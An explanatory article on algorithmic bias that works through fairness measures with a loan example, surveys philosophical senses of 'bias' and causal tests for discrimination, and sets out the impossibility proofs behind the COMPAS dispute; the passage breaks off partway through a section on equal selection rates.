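# Algorithmic bias: what counts as bias and which corrections are legitimate

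## How algorithmic decisions work and how they are measured

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system that scores or sorts people to produce worse results for some groups than for others, when there is good reason to object to the difference. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to choose whom to interview, courts to help set bail and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. The members of each group usually share a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race, sex, age or disability that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age.

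People disagree about which systems are biased, in large part because there are several ways to measure a gap between two groups. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same set of decisions.

### From past cases to a decision

A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay a loan, but it has records of former borrowers. These contain inputs, such as each borrower's income, debts and credit history, and a label, which records how the loan turned out. A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect the inputs with the label. The result is a model, a rule for predicting the outcome for people who are not in the records. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes the ideal rule as a lookup table that gives, for every combination of inputs, the share of people with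 those inputs who had the outcome. No lender has enough past borrowers to fill in such a table, so the algorithm approximates it.

The model produces a score, such as a 90 per cent chance of repayment. The lender then picks a threshold and approves everyone at or above it. Where the threshold should go depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A lender loses much more on a bad loan than it earns in interest on a good one, so the threshold should be higher than the 50 per cent that would make sense if wrong approvals and wrong refusals were equally bad. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan assume, for illustration, that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, in which case a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment is above six in seven, or about 86 per cent. This calculation includes only the lender's costs, not the harm to a creditworthy applicant who just misses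 the threshold.

The label may be unreliable too. The same chapter analyzes credit data that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published on 174,047 people. The label recorded whether a person had been at least 90 days late on one or more accounts, or had acquired a public record item or a new collection agency account, rather than whether they had defaulted. Somebody who fell three months behind on one card and then paid in full gets the same label as somebody who never paid. If a label like this is skewed against a group, the model will tend to reproduce the skew, and so will any measure of fairness that counts mistakes by comparing predictions with the label.

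A model with many inputs can make nearly the same decisions after the protected characteristic is deleted from its data, because permitted inputs can act as proxies. A proxy is an input that can stand in for the protected characteristic because the two are correlated. A single proxy may be weak. When Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan were writing, a visit to Pinterest was slightly more likely to come from a woman, which is not enough to guess anyone's sex. But a whole browsing history contains many such hints, which together allow a fairly accurate guess.

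### Two groups of loan applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 people in group B apply for a loan, and that 600 in group A and 400 in group B would repay it. The base rates, meaning the shares who would repay, are therefore 60 and 40 per cent. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. A "positive" here is a prediction of repayment, and it benefits the applicant, who gets the loan.

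| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 120 | 80 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives) | 80 | 120 |
| Would not repay, refused (true negatives) | 320 | 480 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A real lender has to estimate two of these four rows, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

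Every common measure of the yes-or-no decision is a fraction built from these counts.

| Measure | Fraction | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all who would repay ÷ all applicants | 600/1,000 = 60% | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| Selection rate | all approved ÷ all applicants | 560/1,000 = 56% | 440/1,000 = 44% |
| False positive rate | approved who would not repay ÷ all who would not repay | 80/400 = 20% | 120/600 = 20% |
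| False negative rate | refused who would repay ÷ all who would repay | 120/600 = 20% | 80/400 = 20% |
| Share of approved who repay | approved who would repay ÷ all approved | 480/560 = 85.7% | 320/440 = 72.7% |

Under equal selection rates, which researchers also call demographic or statistical parity, the same share of each group gets the loan. In the example, the rates differ by 12 percentage points. The measure ignores the label, which is an advantage if the label is untrustworthy and a weakness otherwise. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. More of the people it hires from the second group will turn out to be unqualified, and that group will acquire a bad track record through no fault of its own.

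Equal error rates (called equalized odds or separation in the technical literature) mean that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in both groups, as they are in this example. An applicant who would repay has a one in five chance of being wrongly refused, whichever group they belong to. Published definitions sometimes use the wrong denominator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone predicted to be positive, rather than of everyone who is actually negative. That share is 14.3 per cent in group A and 27.3 per cent in group B, so using it makes the error rates in this example look unequal.

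Predictive parity requires that the same share of people predicted positive in each group turn out positive. The example doesn't meet this requirement either, since the share is 85.7 per cent in group A and 72.7 per cent in group B. The difference matters to a lender. If a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, the lender breaks even on group A, where the earnings from 480 good loans cover the losses from 80 bad ones. On group B, it has a net loss equal to the earnings from 400 good loans.

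### The score behind the decision

A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, 70 per cent of the people with a score of 70 per cent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. This does not mean that each of those people has a 70 per cent chance of the outcome in any deeper sense, since the score describes the set of people who share it.

Calibration and predictive parity are different measures, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns against using the terms interchangeably. To see the difference in the loan example, suppose the model produces only four scores and the lender approves everyone who scores 50 per cent or above.

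| Score | Group A: applicants (of whom would repay) | Group B: applicants (of whom would repay) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 (450) | 250 (225) |
| 50% | 60 (30) | 190 (95) |
| 30% | 380 (114) | 120 (36) |
| 10% | 60 (6) | 440 (44) |

These numbers produce the same approvals and refusals as the example, and the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Approved applicants from group B still repay less often, because the threshold approves scores of both 50 and 90 per cent, and a larger share of group B's approved applicants score 50.

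Calibration is also the easiest of these properties to achieve. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. They made no fairness adjustment, yet the model's scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. That tends to happen when a model can detect group membership from its inputs. So requiring calibration will often change little about how lenders build their models.

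Suppose the lender wants equal selection rates. No single threshold can achieve this unless it approves everybody or nobody. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the lender approves 500 people from group A and 250 from group B; at 30 per cent, it approves 940 and 560. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that this is typical, and that the same holds for equal error rates. The lender can equalise selection rates by using a separate threshold for each group. With 50 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B, it approves 560 people from each.

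A change of this kind is a correction, meaning any change to a system's data, model, threshold or use that is meant to reduce a bias. It is a group-aware correction because the lender has to know which group an applicant belongs to. It also changes the other measures. Group B's false positive rate rises from 20 to 34 per cent, its false negative rate falls from 20 to 11 per cent, and the share of its approved applicants who repay drops to 63.6 per cent. This conflict between measures has been proved to arise whenever base rates differ, except in special cases.

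Real credit scores behave in much the same way. When Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan set thresholds on the Federal Reserve data so that every racial group had the same acceptance rate, the false positive rate for Black borrowers was more than three times that for Asian borrowers. An earlier analysis of the same scores, which they cite, found that a single threshold for everyone earned the lender more profit than equal error rates, which in turn earned more than equal selection rates.

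### When a positive is a burden

In criminal justice, a positive is usually bad for the person being scored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a state that scores the people it arrests on how likely they are to commit another crime, and uses the score to help set bail. A positive means "high risk" and can lead to high bail or denial of bail. A false positive is someone who stays in jail although they would have committed no crime, whereas in the loan example it is someone who got a loan and did not repay it. Advocates who want to protect individuals from wrongful harm will therefore watch the false positive rate in a bail system and the false negative rate in a loan system.

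The same problem can arise within lending, because many analysts predict default and call it the positive. Relabelling the example this way changes no decisions, but it swaps false positives and false negatives. Predictive parity now compares the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, which is 320 of 440 in group A (72.7 per cent) and 480 of 560 in group B (85.7 per cent), the same two percentages as before but with the groups reversed.

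### From a gap to a bias

Audits of real systems rarely have such large, round groups. If only 20 people in a group would repay, refusing one more of them raises the group's false negative rate by five percentage points. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) objects to the usual practice of comparing a single number with a fixed limit, because it raises false alarms about small groups and misses real differences between large ones. Ferrara proposes testing whether a gap is bigger than chance would produce, and accepting that some subgroups have too few people to tell.

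We can be certain that a gap is real without knowing what caused it. The difference between 56 and 44 per cent could come from a loan officer's spite, or from a model that accurately recorded the lower incomes that history had left one group with. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call all the measures above "observational" because they depend only on who got which score and which outcome.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, and is close to what European law calls direct discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes it as intentional. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification, regardless of intent, and is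 close to indirect discrimination in European law. According to *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, another chapter of the textbook, the effect must be avoidable as well as unjustified. A case can therefore depend on whether there was a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice or model that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

Whether disparate impact still applies to American loans is disputed. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending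 Protections*).

Where disparate impact and disparate treatment both apply, they can conflict. A single threshold that approves 56 per cent of one group and 44 per cent of another invites a complaint of disparate impact, but using separate thresholds to close the gap invites a complaint of disparate treatment. A gap alone does not establish bias. *Relative notions of fairness*, also from the textbook, points out that the whole purpose of a scoring model is to tell people apart. The lender in the example approves a smaller share of group B, and a smaller share of the borrowers it approves from that group repay, but it makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. Which of these gaps, if any, is a bias, and what may the lender do about it?

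## Conceptual analysis of what "bias" means

Whether the lender's gaps are biases depends partly on what "bias" means. The word has several senses, and a system can be biased in one but not another. Three cases help distinguish them. One is the lender, which has unequal selection rates and equal error rates. Stinson (2022) describes the other two in *Fuck the Algorithm*.

In the 2020/2021 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned online students to virtual classrooms in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire teachers, and the classrooms at the end of the alphabet had to wait for theirs. Children whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late.

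Britain cancelled its 2020 A-levels, the exams that decide university places, because of the pandemic. The authorities used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades so that overall results would resemble those of earlier years. It relied heavily on each school's past results, so if no student at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, nobody there could get one. Students at private schools fared better on average than students at state schools in poor neighbourhoods, and angry protests followed.

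### Systematic and unfair

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper "Bias in Computer Systems" gave an early and influential definition. Under this definition, a system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A loan refusal caused by a random glitch is therefore not bias, because it isn't systematic, and neither is a consistent error that treats nobody unfairly.

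The Toronto case fits this definition because the rule delayed every child whose surname came at the end of the alphabet, and a surname's first letter is no reason to give a child less schooling. The exam case also fits, since earlier students' grades are a poor ground for judging a later student's achievement. The lender is harder to classify. Its gap is systematic, but whether it counts as bias depends on whether income is a reasonable ground when past discrimination has lowered one group's income. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether the lender is biased.

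Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers' attitudes. Technical bias comes from the design, as when a small screen hides some options. Emergent bias appears in use, as when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

These categories overlap. Stinson's example is Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps in the road and reported them to a system for allocating repairs. Wealthy neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so more reports came from them. The bias could count as preexisting (unequal wealth), technical (reliance on certain phones) or emergent (users who differed from those the designers expected). Instead of using these categories, Stinson proposes asking where in the system the bias occurs and, separately, who is responsible for it.

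### Statistical bias

Statisticians use "bias" without any moral meaning. An estimator is a procedure for guessing an unknown quantity from data. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) defines statistical bias as the difference between the estimator's expected value and the true value. The expected value is the average guess over many samples, so one unlucky sample does not make an estimator biased.

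Suppose an analyst uses a random sample of 20 people from group B to estimate what share of the group would repay a loan. The true figure is 40 per cent. The share of the sample who repaid is an unbiased estimator because it averages 40 per cent over many samples, but any one sample will typically miss by about 11 percentage points. A second analyst averages the sample share with 50 per cent, the repayment rate for both groups combined. This estimator is biased because it averages 45 per cent over many samples, yet it typically misses by only about 7 points. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives this kind of reliability on small samples as a good reason to choose a biased estimator.

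The second estimator overestimates group B's rate by five points. It would average 55 per cent for group A, whose true rate is 60. Its errors therefore favour group B and disadvantage group A, but whether that is unfair is a separate question.

An unbiased estimator can also serve an unjust purpose. A complete list of convictions gives an accurate estimate of how many people in each group have been convicted. The same figure may be a badly biased estimate of how many have committed a crime because, as Stinson notes, police and judges do not choose at random whom to stop, suspect or believe. The exam algorithm could likewise have been right on average for a weak school while always being too harsh on that school's best student.

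### Departures from a norm or a symmetry

Danks and London try to cover all these uses by defining bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. When they were writing, women made up 7.8 per cent of American aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the population, but we need a moral standard and more facts to judge whether either is a moral bias.

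On this view, a developer may have to introduce one bias to remove another. Danks and London imagine a model that allocates health care and so will affect the population's future health. If the current distribution of care is unjust, the developer might train the model on data that reflect a better distribution. The model would then be statistically biased but morally unbiased.

In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) object that defining bias as deviation from a standard includes too much. Every crime deviates from a legal standard, but we don't call a burglary a bias. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) use a slightly narrower definition, *systematic* deviation from a norm, which would exclude a single burglary but not a long series of them.

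Waters and Honenberger prefer an account from the philosopher Thomas Kelly's 2022 book on bias. Kelly starts with the idea that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, then notes that we also call coins biased, even though no wrongdoing is involved. A biased coin violates a symmetry, because heads and tails should come up equally often. Waters and Honenberger accordingly define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A court that jails burglars from one neighbourhood and fines those from another is biased in this sense, while burglary itself violates no obvious symmetry.

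Many asymmetries are useful because a system has to reflect real differences in the world to be accurate. Waters and Honenberger think a bias is unacceptable only if it makes the system inaccurate, allocates resources unfairly, or breaks a valid rule of reasoning, such as a law of probability. Even then, other benefits may outweigh it.

The lender preserves the symmetry of error rates but breaks the symmetry of selection rates, so whether it is biased depends on which symmetry is "contextually relevant." Waters and Honenberger classify a model of reoffending as unacceptable if its false positive rate is higher for African Americans than for white Americans. Someone who thinks fairness requires only calibrated scores would disagree, and the definition does not determine who is right.

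### Bias as injustice

Edenberg and Wood are wary of neutral definitions of bias. They argue that when the public demands an end to algorithmic bias, it is asking for an end to prejudice and social injustice. If bias is any deviation from any standard, no system can ever be free of it, and opponents of change can dismiss the public's demand as impossible to meet.

This sense of the word needs an account of injustice. Stinson borrows one from the philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner, who consider a thing oppressive if it is biased in the same direction as an oppressive system, is a product of that system, and helps to sustain it. The exam algorithm meets the first and third conditions because it deprived disadvantaged students of university places. Stinson thinks it probably meets the second too, because its designers failed to consider that a talented student might attend a weak school,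 but this is a conjecture about what the designers were thinking. The Toronto rule is unfair in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense but does not clearly meet these conditions, because nothing suggests that an oppressive system produced the decision to sort by surname.

Edenberg and Wood concede that people disagree about justice as much as they do about bias. But they argue, following the political philosopher John Rawls, that any reasonable theory of justice must condemn certain clear wrongs, such as racial discrimination. This argument helps with blatant cases but not much with the lender's case, where people dispute whether there is a wrong at all.

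### Whether algorithms themselves can be biased

In June 2020, Twitter users shared a picture in which a program for sharpening blurry photographs had turned Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Others go further and think it is a mistake to call any algorithm biased, since algorithms are mathematics.

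Stinson attributes part of the disagreement to different meanings of "algorithm". Bare mathematics cannot be biased, while a whole decision system, such as a police force's use of facial recognition, obviously can be. The interesting sense is the intermediate one, a set of rules for carrying out a specific task. Sorting people alphabetically is harmless when it divides them among conference registration desks. It becomes discriminatory when people late in the alphabet go without something they need, because surnames are unevenly distributed across racial groups. In US census data from 2000, 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people. The Toronto boards could not have solved their problem by correcting the data, because the only data to change were the children's surnames.

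A rule can cause bias even when the data are complete. K-means, a common method for sorting data into clusters, places a fixed number of centres so that the points are, in total, as close as possible to them. A similar rule could be used to place two clinics along a road where 100 people live at kilometre 0, 100 at kilometre 10 and two at kilometre 20. The rule would put the clinics at 0 and 10. The two people at kilometre 20 would then travel 10 kilometres each and everyone else none, for a total of 20 kilometres. Moving either clinic to kilometre 20 would raise the total to 1,000 kilometres.

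Stinson cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues that demonstrates this tilt towards the larger group and removes it by changing what the method minimises. But the tilt is not necessarily unjust, since it would be hard to argue that 100 people should each travel ten kilometres to save two people the same trip.

According to Stinson, statistical bias leads to moral bias when a rule of this kind governs something important. Developers often maximise average accuracy. If 90 per cent of patients belong to a majority group, a model that is right for 95 per cent of the majority and 70 per cent of the minority has an average accuracy of 92.5 per cent. A model that is right for 92 per cent of the majority and 90 per cent of the minority averages only 91.8 per cent. A developer who looks only at the average will choose the first model, and the minority will get worse care. Blood-oxygen monitors are a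 real example of a device that works worse for a minority. Manufacturers calibrated them for lighter skin, and they often miss clinically important oxygen levels in people with darker skin.

Fazelpour and Danks argue that a model can itself be biased, unlike a hammer, which people can only use in biased ways. They reason that a model comes from optimising some measure of success, and whoever picks the measure decides that some kinds of performance matter more than others. Data are therefore not the only source of bias, though LeCun may have been right to blame them for the Obama picture.

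### Where bias enters

Fazelpour and Danks use the example of a university that wants to predict which students will succeed. The university must first decide what problem to solve. If it asks which individuals are at risk of low grades, it will tend to offer help to individuals and may neglect goals for the whole student body, such as diversity.

Next, the university has to choose a measure of "success". If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades will rate them lower than one that predicts second-year grades. A well-known American health-care algorithm had a similar problem, because it predicted the cost of patients' care rather than their need for it.

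The sample may leave people out. A survey that the university hands out at its counselling service will miss students who never go there, and the university, like the lender, never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. More data can fix some of these gaps, but it doesn't help when the sample is accurate and the university itself is racist, because the model will then correctly learn that minority students are less likely to succeed there.

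A developer may have to accept one bias or another when choosing inputs. Danks and London point out that using a legally forbidden input violates a legal standard, but omitting it can make the predictions less accurate.

Finally, a model's effects can depend on how it is used. The model trained on first-year grades may harm minority students if the admissions office uses it, but benefit them if the university uses it to decide who gets extra support. We also sometimes need to know what a system was intended for before we can say where its bias came from. Danks and London describe a self-driving car that learned to drive only in Pittsburgh. If its makers intended it for the whole United States, the fault lies in the training data. If somebody then takes it to Britain, where people drive on the left, the fault lies in using it somewhere it wasn't intended for.

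### Where the bias is and who answers for it

Edenberg and Wood warn that such distinctions can help companies avoid responsibility. In 2022, Prisma Labs added a feature to its Lensa app that turned users' selfies into artistic portraits. Many women received highly sexualised pictures. One reporter, an Asian woman, got topless avatars, while her male colleagues were shown as astronauts and warriors. The company explained that the underlying model had learned from unfiltered internet content and so reflected human biases.

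This was a reasonable account of where the bias entered, but Edenberg and Wood reply that people chose to train the model on that content and could have foreseen the result. They also report that Nissenbaum now regards attempts to "solve" bias as a "seductive diversion" from asking whether anyone should build a system at all.

Edenberg and Wood are warning about how people use the distinctions, and they still see great value in being specific about where a problem occurs and whom it affects. Stinson separates the location of a bias from responsibility for it, which guards against the company's excuse. Even if the bias is in the data, the people who chose the data may have been reckless (they knowingly took an unreasonable risk) or negligent (they should have known of the risk but did not).

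### Proxies, and what race and sex are

To decide when using a trait that correlates with race or sex amounts to using race or sex, many researchers have turned to causation. They ask whether a person would have been treated differently if only their race or sex had been different. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes a 2020 description by the US Supreme Court of such a "but-for" test, which changes one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. Correlation alone is too broad a test because it would rule out income and most other useful inputs, while a test of intention would miss the Toronto boards, which had no wish to sort children by race.

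The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, and women sometimes did slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this with two equations. Department choice depends on sex, D = f(S), and admission depends on sex and department, A = g(S, D). To find the direct effect of sex, we hold the department fixed and compare, for example, g(male, maths) with g(female, maths). Pearl equates this direct effect with intentional discrimination.

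Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the method rests on a mistake about what sex is. It assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism that we could change without changing the others. They compare sex with being Catholic. Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, not an effect of it. One Catholic can stop going to Mass, but if every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now.

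In the same way, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex is as a social category. Holding the department fixed therefore fails to isolate sex, so a rule that penalises applicants for their choice of department may be acting on sex rather than on a neutral trait correlated with it. Whether the rule discriminates depends on whether it is wrong to act on that part of what being a woman means.

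This argument requires a way to tell which traits are part of a category and which merely accompany it. It also cannot explain every troubling proxy. Having a surname that begins with Z is hardly part of being Chinese-Canadian, yet the Toronto rule mainly affected Chinese-Canadian children.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) defends causal tests against Kohler-Hausmann's 2018 article *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, which makes a related case about race. Weinberger's main example is an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under stereotypically Black or white names and found that the names affected how often applicants were called back. They chose the names using birth records and a survey, and left out Maurice and Jerome because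 the people surveyed did not see them as distinctively Black.

The experiment changed a signal of race rather than anyone's race, by giving the applicant the sort of name they would probably have had if they had been of the other race. Weinberger compares this with testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. We can't turn a forgery into an original, but we can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The value of authenticity is socially constructed, but being authentic is still different from being labelled authentic. Likewise, race can be socially constructed without consisting of the signals people use to recognise it.

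The reply works well for the résumé experiment, but Weinberger limits it to cases where a person or institution detects someone's race, and sets aside indirect proxies such as redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Many algorithmic proxies are closer to redlining. A credit model can lower scores in certain postcodes without detecting anyone's race.

Weinberger also grants that the objection succeeds in some cases. If an employer fires a man for being married to a man, we could compare him with a woman married to a man, whom the employer would have kept, or with a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would also have fired. We cannot tell from facts about the individual which comparison is right. *What is perceived when race is perceived* takes a similar position, accepting that researchers can test for discrimination but arguing that every test depends on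 a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

A protected attribute can also serve as a proxy for a legitimate trait. Danks and London imagine a trait that predicts job performance and is fair to use, but is hard to measure and correlates with sex. They leave open whether an employer may use sex as a proxy for it.

### Which sense should govern

Suppose the lender's statistician calls the loan score unbiased and a rejected applicant from group B calls it biased. The statistician means that the scores match the repayment rates in both groups. The applicant means that the scores perpetuate an old injustice. Both may be right. Conceptual analysis can show that they are not contradicting each other, but it cannot establish which sense of the word should decide who gets a loan, because that depends on what the lender owes its applicants.

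Fazelpour and Danks think this kind of disagreement is harder to accommodate in model design than in politics. People with different values can often support the same policy for different reasons. But different values almost always lead to different optimisation goals, and therefore to different models, so the lender cannot build one without choosing between those values.

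## Mathematical proofs that fairness criteria conflict

When base rates differ between groups, one model usually cannot satisfy every measure of fairness, so a lender has to choose between them. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) trace proofs of this kind to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers were comparing definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests. The modern proofs followed a 2016 dispute about a risk score that American courts use.

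### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica matched them with court and jail records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports error rates for 7,214 defendants, with every score of 5 or more counted as "higher risk".

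| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

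Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score, and ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against them. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the score predicted about equally well for both groups, as the last row shows. It argued that an unbiased rule can be expected to produce unequal error rates when groups have different distributions of scores. It also said that the errors ProPublica had counted were of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice, since a judge knows a defendant's score but can't know whether the defendant will reoffend.

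ProPublica answered that things look different to a defendant who gets a high score and would not have reoffended. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman as saying that the same system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. ProPublica also wrongly stated that 45 per cent of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified, compared with 23 per cent of white ones. Those figures are the percentages of defendants who did not reoffend but had received higher-risk scores. Of the defendants with higher-risk scores, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants did not reoffend.

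*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious problem in ProPublica's data. A mistake in applying the two-year cut-off had left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended. ProPublica's central finding still holds because the correction barely changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only among those who did.

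### Why equal predictive value forces unequal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' figures are arithmetically related. For a group of N people with base rate p, TPR is the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate), FPR is the false positive rate, and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

The group has pN people with the outcome, so the number of true positives is TPR × pN. It has (1 − p)N people without the outcome, so the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − p)N. Among all the positive predictions, a share PPV are right and a share 1 − PPV are wrong, which means that

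false positives ÷ true positives = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.

Putting the two counts into this equation and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

**FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR**

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, the right-hand side differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. The only exception is a model that produces no false positives.

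In the loan example, group A has a base rate of 60 per cent, a PPV of 85.7 per cent and a TPR of 80 per cent. The identity gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8, which is 20 per cent. For group B, whose PPV is 72.7 per cent, it gives 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.8, which is also 20 per cent. Because the base rates differ, the error rates are equal here only because the PPVs differ too.

If the lender requires a PPV of 85.7 per cent in both groups and still approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay, group B's false positive rate must be 0.667 × 0.167 × 0.8, or 8.9 per cent, while group A's stays at 20 per cent. The lender could not keep group B's rate at 20 per cent by approving more good borrowers. At that rate it would make 120 bad loans in group B and need 720 good ones to reach the required PPV, but only 400 people in the group would repay.

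Chouldechova lists three options for COMPAS, each of which gives up one kind of equality. The first keeps PPV and false positive rates equal and lets false negative rates differ. Lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level this way would raise the Black false negative rate from 28 to about 70 per cent, so the tool would miss most Black reoffenders. The second lets false positive rates differ. The third equalises both error rates and lets PPV differ, for example by using a separate cut-off for each group. Chouldechova thinks the third may be preferable in some cases, because the first two reduce the disparity among either reoffenders or non-reoffenders but risk increasing it among the rest.

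If a higher-risk score always added a year to a sentence, Black people who would not have reoffended would get sentences averaging about two and a half months longer than those of their white counterparts. Chouldechova's formula gives this figure by multiplying one year by the gap in false positive rates. Longer criminal records do not fully explain that gap. Before any adjustment, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black non-reoffenders as for white non-reoffenders. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

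### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within groups, people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group. The last two conditions extend equal error rates to scores. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

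The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Because calibrated scores match the actual shares of people with the outcome, a group's average score must equal its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. But the equation fixes the ratio of x to 1 − y at p ÷ (1 − p), which differs between groups with different base rates. For such groups, all three conditions can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0. Prediction is then perfect, because everyone with the outcome scores 100 per cent and everyone else scores zero. If base rates are equal, a lender can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score. That score is useless, but a more informative one may also exist.

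The calibrated four-level score in the loan example breaks both of the other conditions. People who would repay average 75.8 per cent in group A and 66.3 per cent in group B, while people who would not repay average 36.3 and 22.5 per cent. Yet approving everyone who scores 50 per cent or more produces equal error rates. This is possible because the theorem restricts the scores themselves, and a decision discards some of their information. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, credit Reich and Vijaykumar with showing in 2020 that calibrated scores can be reconciled with equal error rates in the resulting decisions. Chouldechova's identity still rules out predictive parity for the decisions in the example.

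Neither proof depends on how the predictions are made, so a judge who estimated each defendant's risk without a computer would face the same conflict.

### Equal selection rates

Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate combines the approvals of people who have the outcome and of people who do not:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

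If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

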